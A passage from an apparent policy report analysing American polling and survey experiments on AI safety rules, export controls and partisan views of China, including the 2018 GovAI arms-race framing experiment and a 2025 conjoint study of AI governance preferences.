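The theft of model weights fits the national security argument because the thief is often a foreign state and the remedy is better security at the lab. The AI Policy Institute has never used the term "model weights" in these questions, but in January 2025 it asked 1,228 people about mandatory cybersecurity standards to protect advanced AI "from theft by foreign adversaries". *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports support from 66 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats.

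It then asked about cybersecurity requirements again, this time with arguments on each side. Supporters wanted to protect vital systems from adversaries "like China", and opponents called the requirements burdensome regulation that would deter innovation. In each party, 64% supported the requirements and 16% opposed them. Support was only two points lower among Republicans and four points lower among Democrats than when the question was asked without the arguments.

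A year later the institute described the purpose as preventing foreign governments from "obtaining access to proprietary AI technology". It put that question to 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts in January 2026, for *Generic Toplines* (2026), and repeated it word for word in the national survey in June. Each poll also asked about exports. In 2024 and 2025 the proposal was to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries, and in 2026 it was to place export controls on AI software and hardware.

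| Poll | Cybersecurity rules: Republicans / Democrats | Export limits: Republicans / Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024, 1,040 Americans | No party figures | 73% / 59% |
| January 2025, 1,228 people | 66% / 68% | 66% / 62% |
| January 2026, ten House districts | 69% / 68% | 55% / 45% |
| June 2026, likely voters nationwide | 71% / 65% | 72% / 61% |

The parties are close on cybersecurity in every poll. Republican support was six points higher in June 2026, but that is within the margin of error, and Trump and Harris voters were only a point apart. The 2024 poll also found that most voters wanted tighter security at AI companies and worried about China stealing the companies' most powerful models, though TIME reported these results without a party breakdown. Majorities in both parties support protecting the models, so advocates do not need to win Republicans over. The critics' arguments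 did not divide the parties either, even though they included the complaint about slowing development.

Republicans were more supportive of export limits than Democrats in all four polls, by between 4 and 14 points. This is the most consistent partisan gap in the institute's data, but support for export limits, like support for the export bills in Congress, is weak evidence of support for safety rules at home.

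Between January and June 2026, support for export controls rose by 17 points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats on the same question, so the gap between the parties barely changed. The rise may reflect differences between closely contested districts and the country as a whole, and events in those months may have changed minds. The order of questions also changed. In January respondents heard about export controls before any other policy, while in June they heard about them straight after three statements about losing control of AI.

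A clear Republican lead on a question about priorities disappeared. In January, 78 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats ranked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage above giving developers freedom to innovate. In June, the figures were 74 and 77 percent.

The January 2025 poll also asked which policies would better help the country stay ahead of China. Among Republicans, 45 percent chose export controls and security requirements, and 27 percent chose subsidies and less regulation. Democrats divided 47 to 22. Subsidies and less regulation, the policies favored by the racing argument, thus drew less support in both parties even when the question made staying ahead of China the goal. However, more than a quarter of each party was unsure, and because the preferred answer combined two policies, some respondents may have chosen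 it for the export controls alone.

### Republican voters and the president's name

For Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 750 voters, all Republicans, on 8–10 May, with a margin of error of 4 points. It first asked how concerned they were that foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI to harm Americans, and 83% were at least somewhat concerned. Asking this first may have put enemies in respondents' minds before they reached the policy questions.

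Three of Morning Consult's ten questions named Trump. One said he was considering a plan to let the government test advanced systems for national security risks before release, which 77 percent of respondents supported and 12 percent opposed. Eighty-nine percent agreed with his remark on Fox News that there should be safeguards to prevent "uncontrolled AI agents" from undermining the financial system or the economy.

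A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about similar government testing without naming Trump, and 65 percent of Republicans supported it. The 12-point difference could reflect respondents taking a cue from Trump, or it could reflect the critics' argument, which the institute included and Morning Consult left out.

Republicans gave strong support to several proposals that did not carry the president's name:

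- Eighty-five percent supported independent audits to check that companies' systems are secure and pose no major national security risk. Half supported them strongly.
- Seventy-one percent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. Seventeen percent preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12 percent wanted no testing standards at all.
- Eighty-one percent said the government should have the authority to delay the release of a system if national security experts found that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat.

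The audits got more support than the testing plan that Morning Consult attributed to Trump, so a proposal did not need his name to win support. The question about delays was easy to agree with because respondents had to assume that experts had already found the threat. The general safety wording gets about as much support from the public as a whole. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80 percent of adults would let the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk. That survey included Democrats and independents, so it does not show how Republicans alone would respond to the general wording.

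One question in the Morning Consult survey quoted two members of Trump's team, so his supporters could side with either without abandoning him. This nearly removed loyalty to Trump as a factor in the answers. Sacks, his former AI adviser, had said "We've got to let the private sector cook", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised to make sure "that things stay safe". Seventy-one percent sided with Bessent and 12 percent with Sacks. The wording may have favored Bessent, however, because the introduction referred to "Big Tech companies", an unpopular label, and his statement is hard to disagree with.

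The sponsor had an interest in these results. Rocco's press release for the group, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, says that the group had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing and a permanent enforcement body in the Commerce Department. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, said the administration's "safety-forward messaging" was resonating with voters. A single survey cannot show that, because nobody asked the same voters before they heard the message.

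On 7 May, a day before the Republican survey began, the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov polled 1,000 Americans about a proposal for the White House to vet new AI models for safety. Mitchell (2026), in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans From Cyber Threats*, reported that 90 percent of Trump voters and 79 percent of Harris voters were in favour. In *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, the institute says it had expected Democratic voters to support the policy despite strongly disliking the White House, and they did, though by a smaller margin than Trump voters.

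The institute also asked what the vetting should be for. Eighty-eight percent of voters wanted evaluations for national security and 87 percent wanted them for the wellbeing of children and families, so national security had no real advantage over a domestic purpose. Mitchell does not break these two figures down by party, but neither party can have been far from the average when support was this high.

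Testing was still not compulsory. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes an executive order under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. In June, 62 percent of Republicans had preferred required review and 24 percent voluntary review. The AP-NORC poll suggests that few voters choose a party based on this issue, so the president could choose the less popular option.

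### The office that changed its name

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute to evaluate AI models, and the Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute polled people on establishing the office permanently in law, describing its purpose as reducing harm to national security, public safety and individual rights. Support was 63 percent among Democrats and 48 percent among Republicans.

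By January 2026 the question used the new name, and its description focused on the security risks of American and foreign systems, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Support was 53 percent among Democrats and 52 percent among Republicans, and it rose to 67 and 66 percent in June 2026.

The 15-point gap between the parties had disappeared. Security language may have helped to close it, but the office had also passed from a Democratic president to a Republican one, which could have reassured Republicans and worried Democrats. In the first year, support fell 10 points among Democrats and rose four points among Republicans, so the gap closed mainly because Democratic support fell. The 2026 questions, unlike the 2025 question, included a critics' argument, which would tend to lower support in both parties. Republican support rose despite this, which is the best sign in these polls that a security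 description, a Republican president or both can make a safety office more acceptable to Republicans.

### Support without a foreign enemy

Most Republicans also want rules against AI systems that escape human control. In June 2026, 82 percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Eighty-three percent said companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them, and the same share wanted a guaranteed off switch. Support among Democrats was one to five points higher on each question.

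These numbers are probably inflated. The institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with statements and gave no counterarguments, which encourages people to agree. One statement also presented the risk as a fact. The gap between 83 percent support for an off switch and 65 percent for national-security testing is not good evidence that Republicans care more about control than about spies.

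The institute's questions about regulatory guardrails are a fairer guide, because respondents had to choose between guardrails and no regulation of developers. In January 2025 it asked about safety mandates that covered bioweapons and cyberattacks and required a government board to approve each release. Seventy-four percent of each party chose them, a result that Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* highlighted. In 2026 it dropped the board and asked about guardrails against bioweapons and against AI "evading human control". Republican support was 78 percent in the House districts and 77 percent nationally. Their support stayed high when the question mentioned loss of control, though removing the government board may have made the proposal easier for them to accept.

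The institute's surveys of 3,969 likely voters in eight competitive Senate states had similar results, with 81 percent preferring guardrails and 6 percent preferring no regulation (*New Polling*, 2026).

Security wording adds little measurable Republican support for testing, because most of the Republican voters whom advocates hope to reach with it already support testing. Republicans supported national-security testing no more than a general safety review, and the public supported vetting for national security no more than vetting for children's wellbeing. Republicans clearly lead Democrats in support for export limits, but that policy is itself about China. Security wording can widen the gap between the parties, as it may have done when Democrats were asked about testing by Trump's officials, but majorities of both parties remain in favour.

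## How far Republicans and Democrats differ in their views of China

Republicans are much more hostile to China than Democrats are, which fits their stronger support for export limits. The gap between the parties was about as wide in January 2026 as in 2021, although people in both have warmed to China since 2024. An advocate who relies on fear of China therefore has a more receptive audience among Republicans than among Democrats, but a smaller audience in both parties than two years ago.

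### Rival, competitor or enemy

In the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), "net hostility" to China was 62 points among Republicans, 46 among independents and 24 among Democrats. This is the share of respondents who called China a rival or an adversary minus the share who called it an ally or a potential partner. Respondents could also say they were not sure. YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 1–5 May 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, for American Compass, a conservative think tank that campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

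Net scores exaggerate the gap between the parties, because a switch from a hostile answer to a friendly one counts twice. Seventy-four percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats called China a rival or an adversary. About a quarter of Democrats chose a friendly answer, and nearly as many were unsure.

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they see China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy. In January 2026, 44 percent of Republicans and 14 percent of Democrats chose enemy, while 72 percent of Democrats chose competitor, according to *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy 2026). Pew surveyed 8,512 adults from a panel that it recruits by random sampling, so these figures are more reliable than YouGov's. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

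People who see China as an "enemy" want to guard against it, which suits the security framing of AI, while people who see it as a "competitor" want to outrun it, which suits the racing argument. Majorities of both parties, 63 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans, think China's growing economic power is a greater threat than its military power, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*. Twenty-four percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans think the reverse. Stolen technology is partly an economic worry, so warnings about espionage may still appeal to people more worried about China's economic power. Warnings about weapons probably appeal more to those worried about its military.

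### Opinion since 2021

Pew's figures show how the share of Americans who call China an enemy has changed.

| When Pew asked | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 34% | 53% | 20% | 33 |
| January 2022 | 35% | 52% | 22% | 30 |
| Spring 2022 | 25% | 42% | 12% | 30 |
| Spring 2023 | 38% | 53% | 27% | 26 |
| Spring 2024 | 42% | 59% | 28% | 31 |
| Spring 2025 | 33% | 45% | 22% | 23 |
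| January 2026 | 28% | 44% | 14% | 30 |

The share of Republicans who called China an enemy fell first, by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Over the next ten months it barely changed, while the Democratic share fell by eight points. Hostility can also rise quickly, as it did in the two years after spring 2022, when the share of all adults who called China an enemy rose from 25 to 42 percent.

Other measures show opinion of China warming from a low point in 2023 or 2024. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (2026) reports an average rating of 37 on a scale from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest) in September 2026, which is up from 28 in 2021 but still more cold than warm.

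Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to see China as a serious threat. In 2024, Gallup found that 67 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats named China as the greatest enemy of the United States. Democrats most often named Russia. In July 2025, the Chicago Council, a research organisation, found that 66 percent of Republicans and 44 percent of Democrats saw China's rise as a critical threat.

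The Chicago Council on Global Affairs also asks whether the United States should cooperate with China or work to limit its power. In earlier decades, support for cooperation was generally above 60 percent in every party, according to the Council's *Survey* (2026). In July 2025, 66 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans preferred cooperation, the widest partisan gap since the Council first asked the question in 2006.

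The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) shows that the share of Democrats who wanted to stop American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China fell from 78 percent in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 56 percent a year later. Republican support for a ban held steady at 83 percent. The Council suggests that Democrats shifted because they dislike the higher prices that Trump's tariffs bring, worry more about problems at home, and may distrust his handling of the rivalry. If Trump is the main cause, Democrats could become more hawkish again under a president of their own party.

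Republicans are now divided too. Their support for cooperation rose by 10 points in the year to July 2026, to its highest level since 2019, according to Exame's *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa* (2026). Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports that 57 percent of Republicans outside the MAGA movement prefer cooperation, while 63 percent of MAGA Republicans want to limit China's power. MAGA supporters make up 61 percent of the party. Trump has leaned towards cooperation since the Beijing summit, but in July most of his base still wanted to limit China's power.

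### Younger voters

Age divides Americans on China about as sharply as party does. The figures below compare baby boomers (born 1946–64), Generation X (1965–80), millennials (1981–96) and Generation Z (from 1997). Some come from *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China* (Jin and Kafura, 2026), which analyses the Chicago Council's surveys, and the rest come from American Compass.

| Survey answer | Boomers | Gen X | Millennials | Gen Z |
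|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rise is a critical threat (Jin and Kafura) | 62% | 56% | 43% | 34% |
| China is a rival or adversary (Jin and Kafura) | 69% | 64% | 49% | 43% |
| Net hostility to China (American Compass) | 60 | 41 | 32 | 22 |
| Winning the AI race is very important (American Compass) | 36% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Ban all AI chip sales to China (American Compass) | 69% | 65% | 45% | 39% |

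American Compass surveyed only 122 members of Generation Z, so its margin of error for them is about nine points, but the Council's separate surveys show the same pattern. American Compass also asked how worried people were about China's progress in AI in six areas, including hacking, surveillance and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For each area it subtracted the share with little concern from the share with a lot. Boomers' lowest score across the six areas was 51, and Generation Z's highest was 38.

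Views of China differ more by age among Republicans than among Democrats. Silver and Clancy report that 55 percent of Republicans aged 50 and over call China an enemy, compared with 32 percent of younger Republicans. Among Democrats the figures are 18 and 10 percent. A message about China aimed at Republicans therefore has the most support among older ones, though younger Republicans are still more likely than older Democrats to call China an enemy.

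Young people may not keep these views. The share of boomers who saw China's rise as a critical threat rose from 42 percent in January 2020 to 70 percent in 2023, too fast for ageing to be the cause. Jin and Kafura link the increase to the COVID-19 pandemic. Among Generation Z, the share fell from 50 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2025.

### Who wants to win the AI race

The same divisions appear in polling on AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. So did 56 percent of people aged 65 and over and 26 percent of those under 30.

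Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think the United States was behind China in AI. Forty-three percent of Democrats said China was more advanced and 9 percent said the United States was, compared with 30 and 17 percent of Republicans. In the public as a whole, 36 percent put China ahead, 12 percent put the United States ahead and a third were not sure. A warning that America is losing the race would therefore sound truer to Democrats, although Republicans care more about winning it.

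American Compass asked voters whether winning the AI race was very important, somewhat important or not important. They could also answer that AI "is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress", which 35 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans chose. Twenty-one percent of Democrats said winning was very important, compared with 49 percent of Republicans. In the whole sample, half called winning at least somewhat important (the think tank's summary gives 54 percent, but its chart and text give 50).

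Pew's question did not let respondents deny that there is a race, and 69 percent of Democrats said American leadership was at least somewhat important. In the American Compass survey, which did offer that option, 39 percent of Democrats said the same about winning the race. Many Democrats evidently accept that leadership matters when a pollster assumes there is a race, but doubt that there is one when they can say so. However, the option American Compass offered was also optimistic about technology, so people who reject a race because they think AI is dangerous had no good answer to choose.

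Worry about Chinese leadership in AI seems to depend more on people's views of China than on their familiarity with AI. In its 2025 survey, RAND also asked respondents how familiar they were with applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. After controlling for sex, education and age, people who called themselves more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were about as concerned as other respondents about China becoming the leader. RAND concludes that "broader competitive perspectives regarding China" drive the concern.

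That is a reasonable reading, but RAND's evidence for it is indirect. Respondents rated their own familiarity with AI, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day may know little about what AI could do in a war. The chart also slopes slightly upward. People who know little about AI can fear it too, so equal concern at every level of familiarity does not prove that fear of AI plays no part. RAND also did not publish a party breakdown. Pew's results support RAND's conclusion, since the groups coldest towards China, Republicans and older people, are also the keenest on American leadership in AI. However, these groups may want America to lead in most things.

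Warnings about China can sway Democrats even though they are less hostile toward China than Republicans are. In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, the claim that slowing AI could let China lead reduced support for limits on AI about as much among Democrats as among Republicans. But the share of Democrats who call China an enemy fell by half between 2024 and January 2026, so the same warning might have less effect now.

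### A ban on chip sales

The parties agree more about keeping AI chips from China than about China itself. American Compass asked about chip sales in two steps. YouGov first told respondents that the United States was far ahead of China in advanced AI chips. It then asked them to choose between two arguments, that the United States should sell the chips so American companies would lead the Chinese market, or that it should prohibit sales to keep the biggest possible lead. Next, YouGov described a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, and gave arguments for and against it. Respondents could move to the compromise or go further in the direction they had already chosen.

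Fifty-eight percent ended up wanting to ban all chip sales to China, including 67 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats. Another 29 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats would sell China only the less advanced chips. So 96 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats would keep the most advanced chips from China, and the parties differ mainly over the less advanced ones.

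The question's wording may have slightly raised support for the ban, because the case for prohibiting sales included a rebuttal, that China would never let an American company control its market anyway, and the case for selling did not include one. American Compass also has a stake in the result. But respondents heard both sides and could choose a moderate option.

YouGov asked the 909 respondents who wanted a full or partial ban which argument for restrictions they found most compelling. Among supporters of a full ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime, and that America should deny China access to it. Another 18 percent chose the argument that China steals American companies' technology and then pushes them out, and 17 percent chose the argument that the United States is in a race and anything it sells to China helps a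 rival. The remaining 21 percent thought none of the arguments was good.

People who want to deny China the chips are thus more open to arguments about AI's dangers than to arguments about a race, which should interest safety advocates. But the winning argument combined two claims, that AI is dangerous and that the Chinese Communist Party would misuse it. A voter can accept both, still think AI is safe enough in American hands, and so have no reason yet to want tests for American developers.

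### Hawks who want a deal

American Compass counts voters as strong China hawks if they call China a rival or adversary, oppose Chinese investment in the United States and oppose chip exports to China. Thirty-nine percent of voters met all three conditions and 12 percent met none. The think tank gives no party breakdown, but 43 percent of Democrats would bar Chinese companies from investing, compared with 74 percent of Republicans, so at most 43 percent of Democrats can be strong hawks.

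Even the strong hawks mostly want better relations with China. YouGov asked whether Trump, at his meeting with Xi the following week, should seek a deal to increase economic cooperation or take "a hard line that will further separate our two economies". Strong hawks preferred the deal by 55 percent to 24, and the public preferred it by 66 to 12. American Compass wants the two economies to separate, so it had no incentive to find this. The hawks may have preferred the deal partly because they supported Trump, who was about to seek one. The question was also about trade and did not mention AI or military matters.

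In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 58 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats called avoiding a military conflict with China a very important goal. But only 23 percent of Republicans thought it very important to work with China on issues of common concern, compared with 66 percent of Democrats. A Republican who wants trade and peace with China may therefore still distrust an agreement with Beijing on AI.

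The greater difficulty for safety advocates is that hostility to China can lead voters to want faster AI development as easily as more caution. Republicans' top goal for relations with China in 2025 was keeping America's technological edge, which 68 percent called very important. Somebody with that goal may want tighter security at American AI laboratories, fewer rules for them, or both. MAGA Republicans are the party's firmest supporters of limiting China's power, and in POLITICO's poll MAGA voters were also less likely than Trump's other voters to put safety ahead of beating China. Loyalty to Trump may explain that preference, but it explains their hostility to China less well, since Trump had been moving towards cooperation.

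## Randomised experiments on how AI policy is framed

A survey experiment can show whether a particular message about China pushes voters towards faster AI development or towards tighter rules, which polls cannot. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford, tested a message about China in a survey experiment in June 2018. They asked about military spending and cooperation with Beijing, not about safety rules for companies. Two studies from late 2025 also used random assignment, but they compared kinds of regulation and kinds of risk, not messages about China.

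### Three articles about an arms race

The experiment was a small part of a long survey on AI that GovAI (2019) published the following January. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and narrowed them to 2,000 who resembled American adults in gender, age, race and education, according to GovAI's *Methodology*. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) say in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that they registered nearly all of their analysis in advance, which stops researchers from searching the data afterwards for a result that looks significant.

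Everyone began with the same prompt, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reproduces. It said that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, and that the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A quarter of the respondents then went straight to the questions. The others read one of three short news articles:

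- The nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The war-risk article said that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

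According to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, respondents had an equal chance of being assigned to each group, so each group had about 500 people. All respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that means giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could mean joint research or common safety standards.

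Both statements mention a downside, which makes them harder to agree with than most poll questions. Respondents still leaned slightly towards agreeing with each. The nationalist and common-humanity articles hardly changed their answers. The war-risk article lowered agreement with military investment. Its readers agreed more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups agreed with the two about equally. GovAI found no clear rise in support for cooperation after any of the articles.

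The size of the war-risk effect is unclear, because GovAI reports a 27 percent decrease in agreement without saying what the percentage is a share of. A fall of 27 percentage points would be very large, but GovAI writes in its *Executive summary* that the article "slightly decreases" support. The figure may instead be a share of the average score. GovAI scored other agreement questions in the survey from −2 to 2. If it scored this one the same way and the average was, say, 0.5, a 27 percent drop would lower it to about 0.37. An effect of that size would mean that a few respondents moved one step down the scale and most did not move.

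Chance is another possible explanation. The experiment tested the effects of three articles on two statements, or six effects in all. If none of the articles had any effect, the probability that at least one result would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold is about 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 percent, unless the researchers adjust for the number of tests. (This treats the six tests as independent, which is not quite right because all three articles share a control group.) The nationalist and common-humanity articles could each have had a small effect that the survey was unable to detect, since the margin of error on a difference in support between two groups of 500 is about six points.

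### Answers that do not exclude each other

Of the respondents who agreed that the United States should cooperate with China, 29 percent also agreed that it should invest more in military AI. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, which means they were almost unrelated.

The war-risk article strengthened that relationship a little. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* lists a correlation of −0.12 among readers of the war-risk article, compared with −0.06 in the control group, −0.03 after the nationalist article and −0.01 after the common-humanity article. Even −0.12 is weak, so although readers of the war-risk article were somewhat more likely to see a conflict between the two policies, most apparently still did not. About one respondent in eight answered "don't know" to each statement, and the share was nearly the same in every group, so the articles did not change the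 results by discouraging people from giving an opinion.

GovAI concluded that campaigners who want to warn about an arms race must explain the trade-off, in particular that American military investment makes Chinese cooperation less likely. It suggested testing longer or more vivid formats, such as opinion articles and videos. Eight years later, CBS News found a similar refusal to choose, as most Americans wanted both to stay ahead of China and to slow AI down.

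Voters who accept talk of a race with China may still favour cooperation or caution, which helps safety advocates. But because many people support both racing and safety rules, a message that raises support for the rules will not necessarily lower support for racing.

### Why the experiment cannot credit the message

Each article changed both the argument and the speaker, so their effects are hard to separate. The articles featuring Musk and Hawking both included a warning of catastrophic war, but only the one with Musk had a clear effect. People may have found Musk more convincing on AI, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have distracted them from the danger. The two articles may also have had similar effects, with one just above the threshold for statistical significance and the other just below it. The nationalist article has the same problem, because a reader who distrusted the Trump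 administration in 2018 could have dismissed its National Security Council official while agreeing with the argument.

Musk has campaigned for Trump since the experiment, so a repeat today would have the further problem that his name would signal a party as well as an opinion.

Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read that an arms race with China was under way, so the nationalist article mostly repeated that premise. That could explain why it had so little effect. In the 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, by contrast, the first question did not mention China, and a warning about a Chinese lead then reduced support for limits. Both results would make sense if a first mention of China changes people's views and repetition does not, but neither survey tested this.

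Opinions on military investment are a poor measure of support for safety rules, since a person can oppose more spending on weapons without wanting the government to test chatbots. GovAI's cooperation statement is a closer measure because it includes common safety standards, but it combines them with joint research between American and Chinese laboratories, which many supporters of safety standards would reject as an espionage risk. None of the articles mentioned stolen models, terrorists or misaligned AI.

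GovAI also did not publish the effects by party, either in its chapter on the experiment or in its additional results. With perhaps 150 Republicans in each group, the sample would have been too small to support strong conclusions.

Democrats were also more supportive of developing AI than Republicans in 2018. The gap was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), after GovAI controlled for age, gender, education, income and religion. Democratic leaders now lean towards rules for AI, so a message promising American progress in AI may appeal to Democrats less than it did then.

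### Other random wordings in the 2018 survey

In another, simpler experiment, GovAI randomly assigned people to rate the quality of AI research in either the United States or China, compared with other industrialised countries. Forty-six percent called American research above average or the best in the world, and 52 percent said so of Chinese research. The average scores differed by only 0.08 points, but the difference was statistically significant.

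The United States was ahead at the time by the measures GovAI lists, such as papers at a leading conference and the number of AI companies. So the public already tended to overrate China well before Chinese models became famous, and the tendency was stronger in the 2026 Pew survey. A campaigner who warns that China is catching up is telling many people something they already believe. GovAI cautioned that exaggerating Chinese capabilities could worsen tensions, and called for research on how accurate information about the two countries affects opinion.

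Another experiment in the survey varied the technology. Respondents read that AI, robots, or both "require careful management", and between 81 and 85 percent agreed with each version. The differences were within the range of chance. Wording has little room to raise agreement that is already this high, so framing may do little to increase support for a popular safety rule.

### Choosing between randomly built rules

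Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, two Swedish political scientists, varied the policy instead of the message. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features a computer draws at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe proposals with three features, each of which had two possible values:

- the aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation
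- the authors of the rules were either government authorities or technology firms
- the rules applied either nationally or internationally

Respondents compared two such proposals side by side, chose one and rated both. They did this nine times, for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the three features vary independently, researchers can work out how much each one adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen. For example, if people choose proposals with a safety aim more often, that cannot be because those proposals came from the government more often.

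The survey company Dynata surveyed 14,239 people for the study in December 2025, in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. Each figure in the table shows how much, in percentage points, changing one feature of a proposal changed the chance that a respondent chose it, while the other features varied at random.

| Change in the proposal | United States | All seven countries | China |
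|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as the aim instead of innovation | +16.8 | +12.5 | +1.3 (could be chance) |
| Technology firms as authors instead of government | −2.8 | −2.9 | −10.5 |
| International rules instead of national ones | +0.4 (could be chance) | +2.9 | −4.0 |

For Americans, a proposal's aim mattered about six times as much as who wrote it. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that, against a random alternative, Americans would choose a safety proposal written by government and applied nationally about 60 percent of the time. They would choose an innovation proposal written by technology firms and applied nationally 40 percent of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg regard this second proposal as close to current American policy.

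The American result on safety has a margin of error of only about 1.5 points because each person made nine choices. However, the sample is an opt-in panel, and 43.5 percent of the Americans failed a demanding attention check that told them to ignore the question and tick "radio" and "TikTok". When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who failed, in all countries, the preferences became slightly stronger, as one would expect if inattentive people answer more or less at random.

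Respondents in this experiment had to give up some technological progress to choose safety, but no rival gained from it, so the experiment did not test the racing argument. Margins for caution were narrowest in the polls in which caution meant that China gained. The 16.8-point preference for safety is therefore weak evidence of what Americans would choose if the innovation proposals also promised to keep them ahead of China. It also does not show what respondents had in mind when they read about "AI harms". The harms in the introductions to the three topics included job losses, biased policing and weapons without human oversight, but not espionage or loss of control.

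Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. This was also true in the part on warfare, even though its introduction mentioned the danger of arms races and respondents across the seven countries preferred international rules for military AI by five points. Chinese respondents preferred national rules. An international safety agreement would therefore start without much public enthusiasm for its international part in either leading AI power, at least when people are also offered national rules with the same aim.

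The American average could hide a partisan split, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about party. They measured left-right ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility. They had predicted that people on the left would prefer government rules more strongly than people on the right, but found only limited support for that. The effect was small, and they reported it only for all seven countries together. Left-leaning people pooled across countries that include Brazil and China are a poor proxy for Democrats.

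Another of their measures gives more reason to suspect a partisan split on international rules. People who wanted their country to work with others on global problems, even if it meant giving up some sovereignty, clearly preferred international rules, while those who did not had almost no preference. The Chicago Council's surveys show that Democrats are much more supportive of cooperation with China than Republicans are. If that difference carries over to AI rules, Democrats may favour an international approach and Republicans a national one, and these preferences would cancel out in an average of 0.4.

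People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally also preferred safety more strongly. Among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker than among others, and the preference for government authorship was 8.6 points stronger. Both estimates cover all seven countries, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. If the pattern holds for Americans, the people most likely to work in congressional offices favour safety as an aim less strongly than the voters they serve.

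### Which risks people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a message test from October 2025, directly compared arguments about AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity). The test's sponsors wanted to know what would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

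The study used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. A message that people pick as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling scores near zero. The method corrects a weakness of ordinary ratings, in which respondents tend to call everything important.

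In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate the importance of managing 13 AI problems on a scale from 0 to 3, and the averages all fell between 2.47 and 2.62. An arms race with China scored 2.52, and "value alignment", the problem of making AI act on human values, scored 2.55. Respondents gave both a 60 percent chance of affecting many Americans within ten years. The similar scores are weak evidence that people fear the race and misalignment equally, because the scale hardly distinguished between any of the problems.

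In the 2025 test, messages about jobs scored highest, closely followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest. One message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average.

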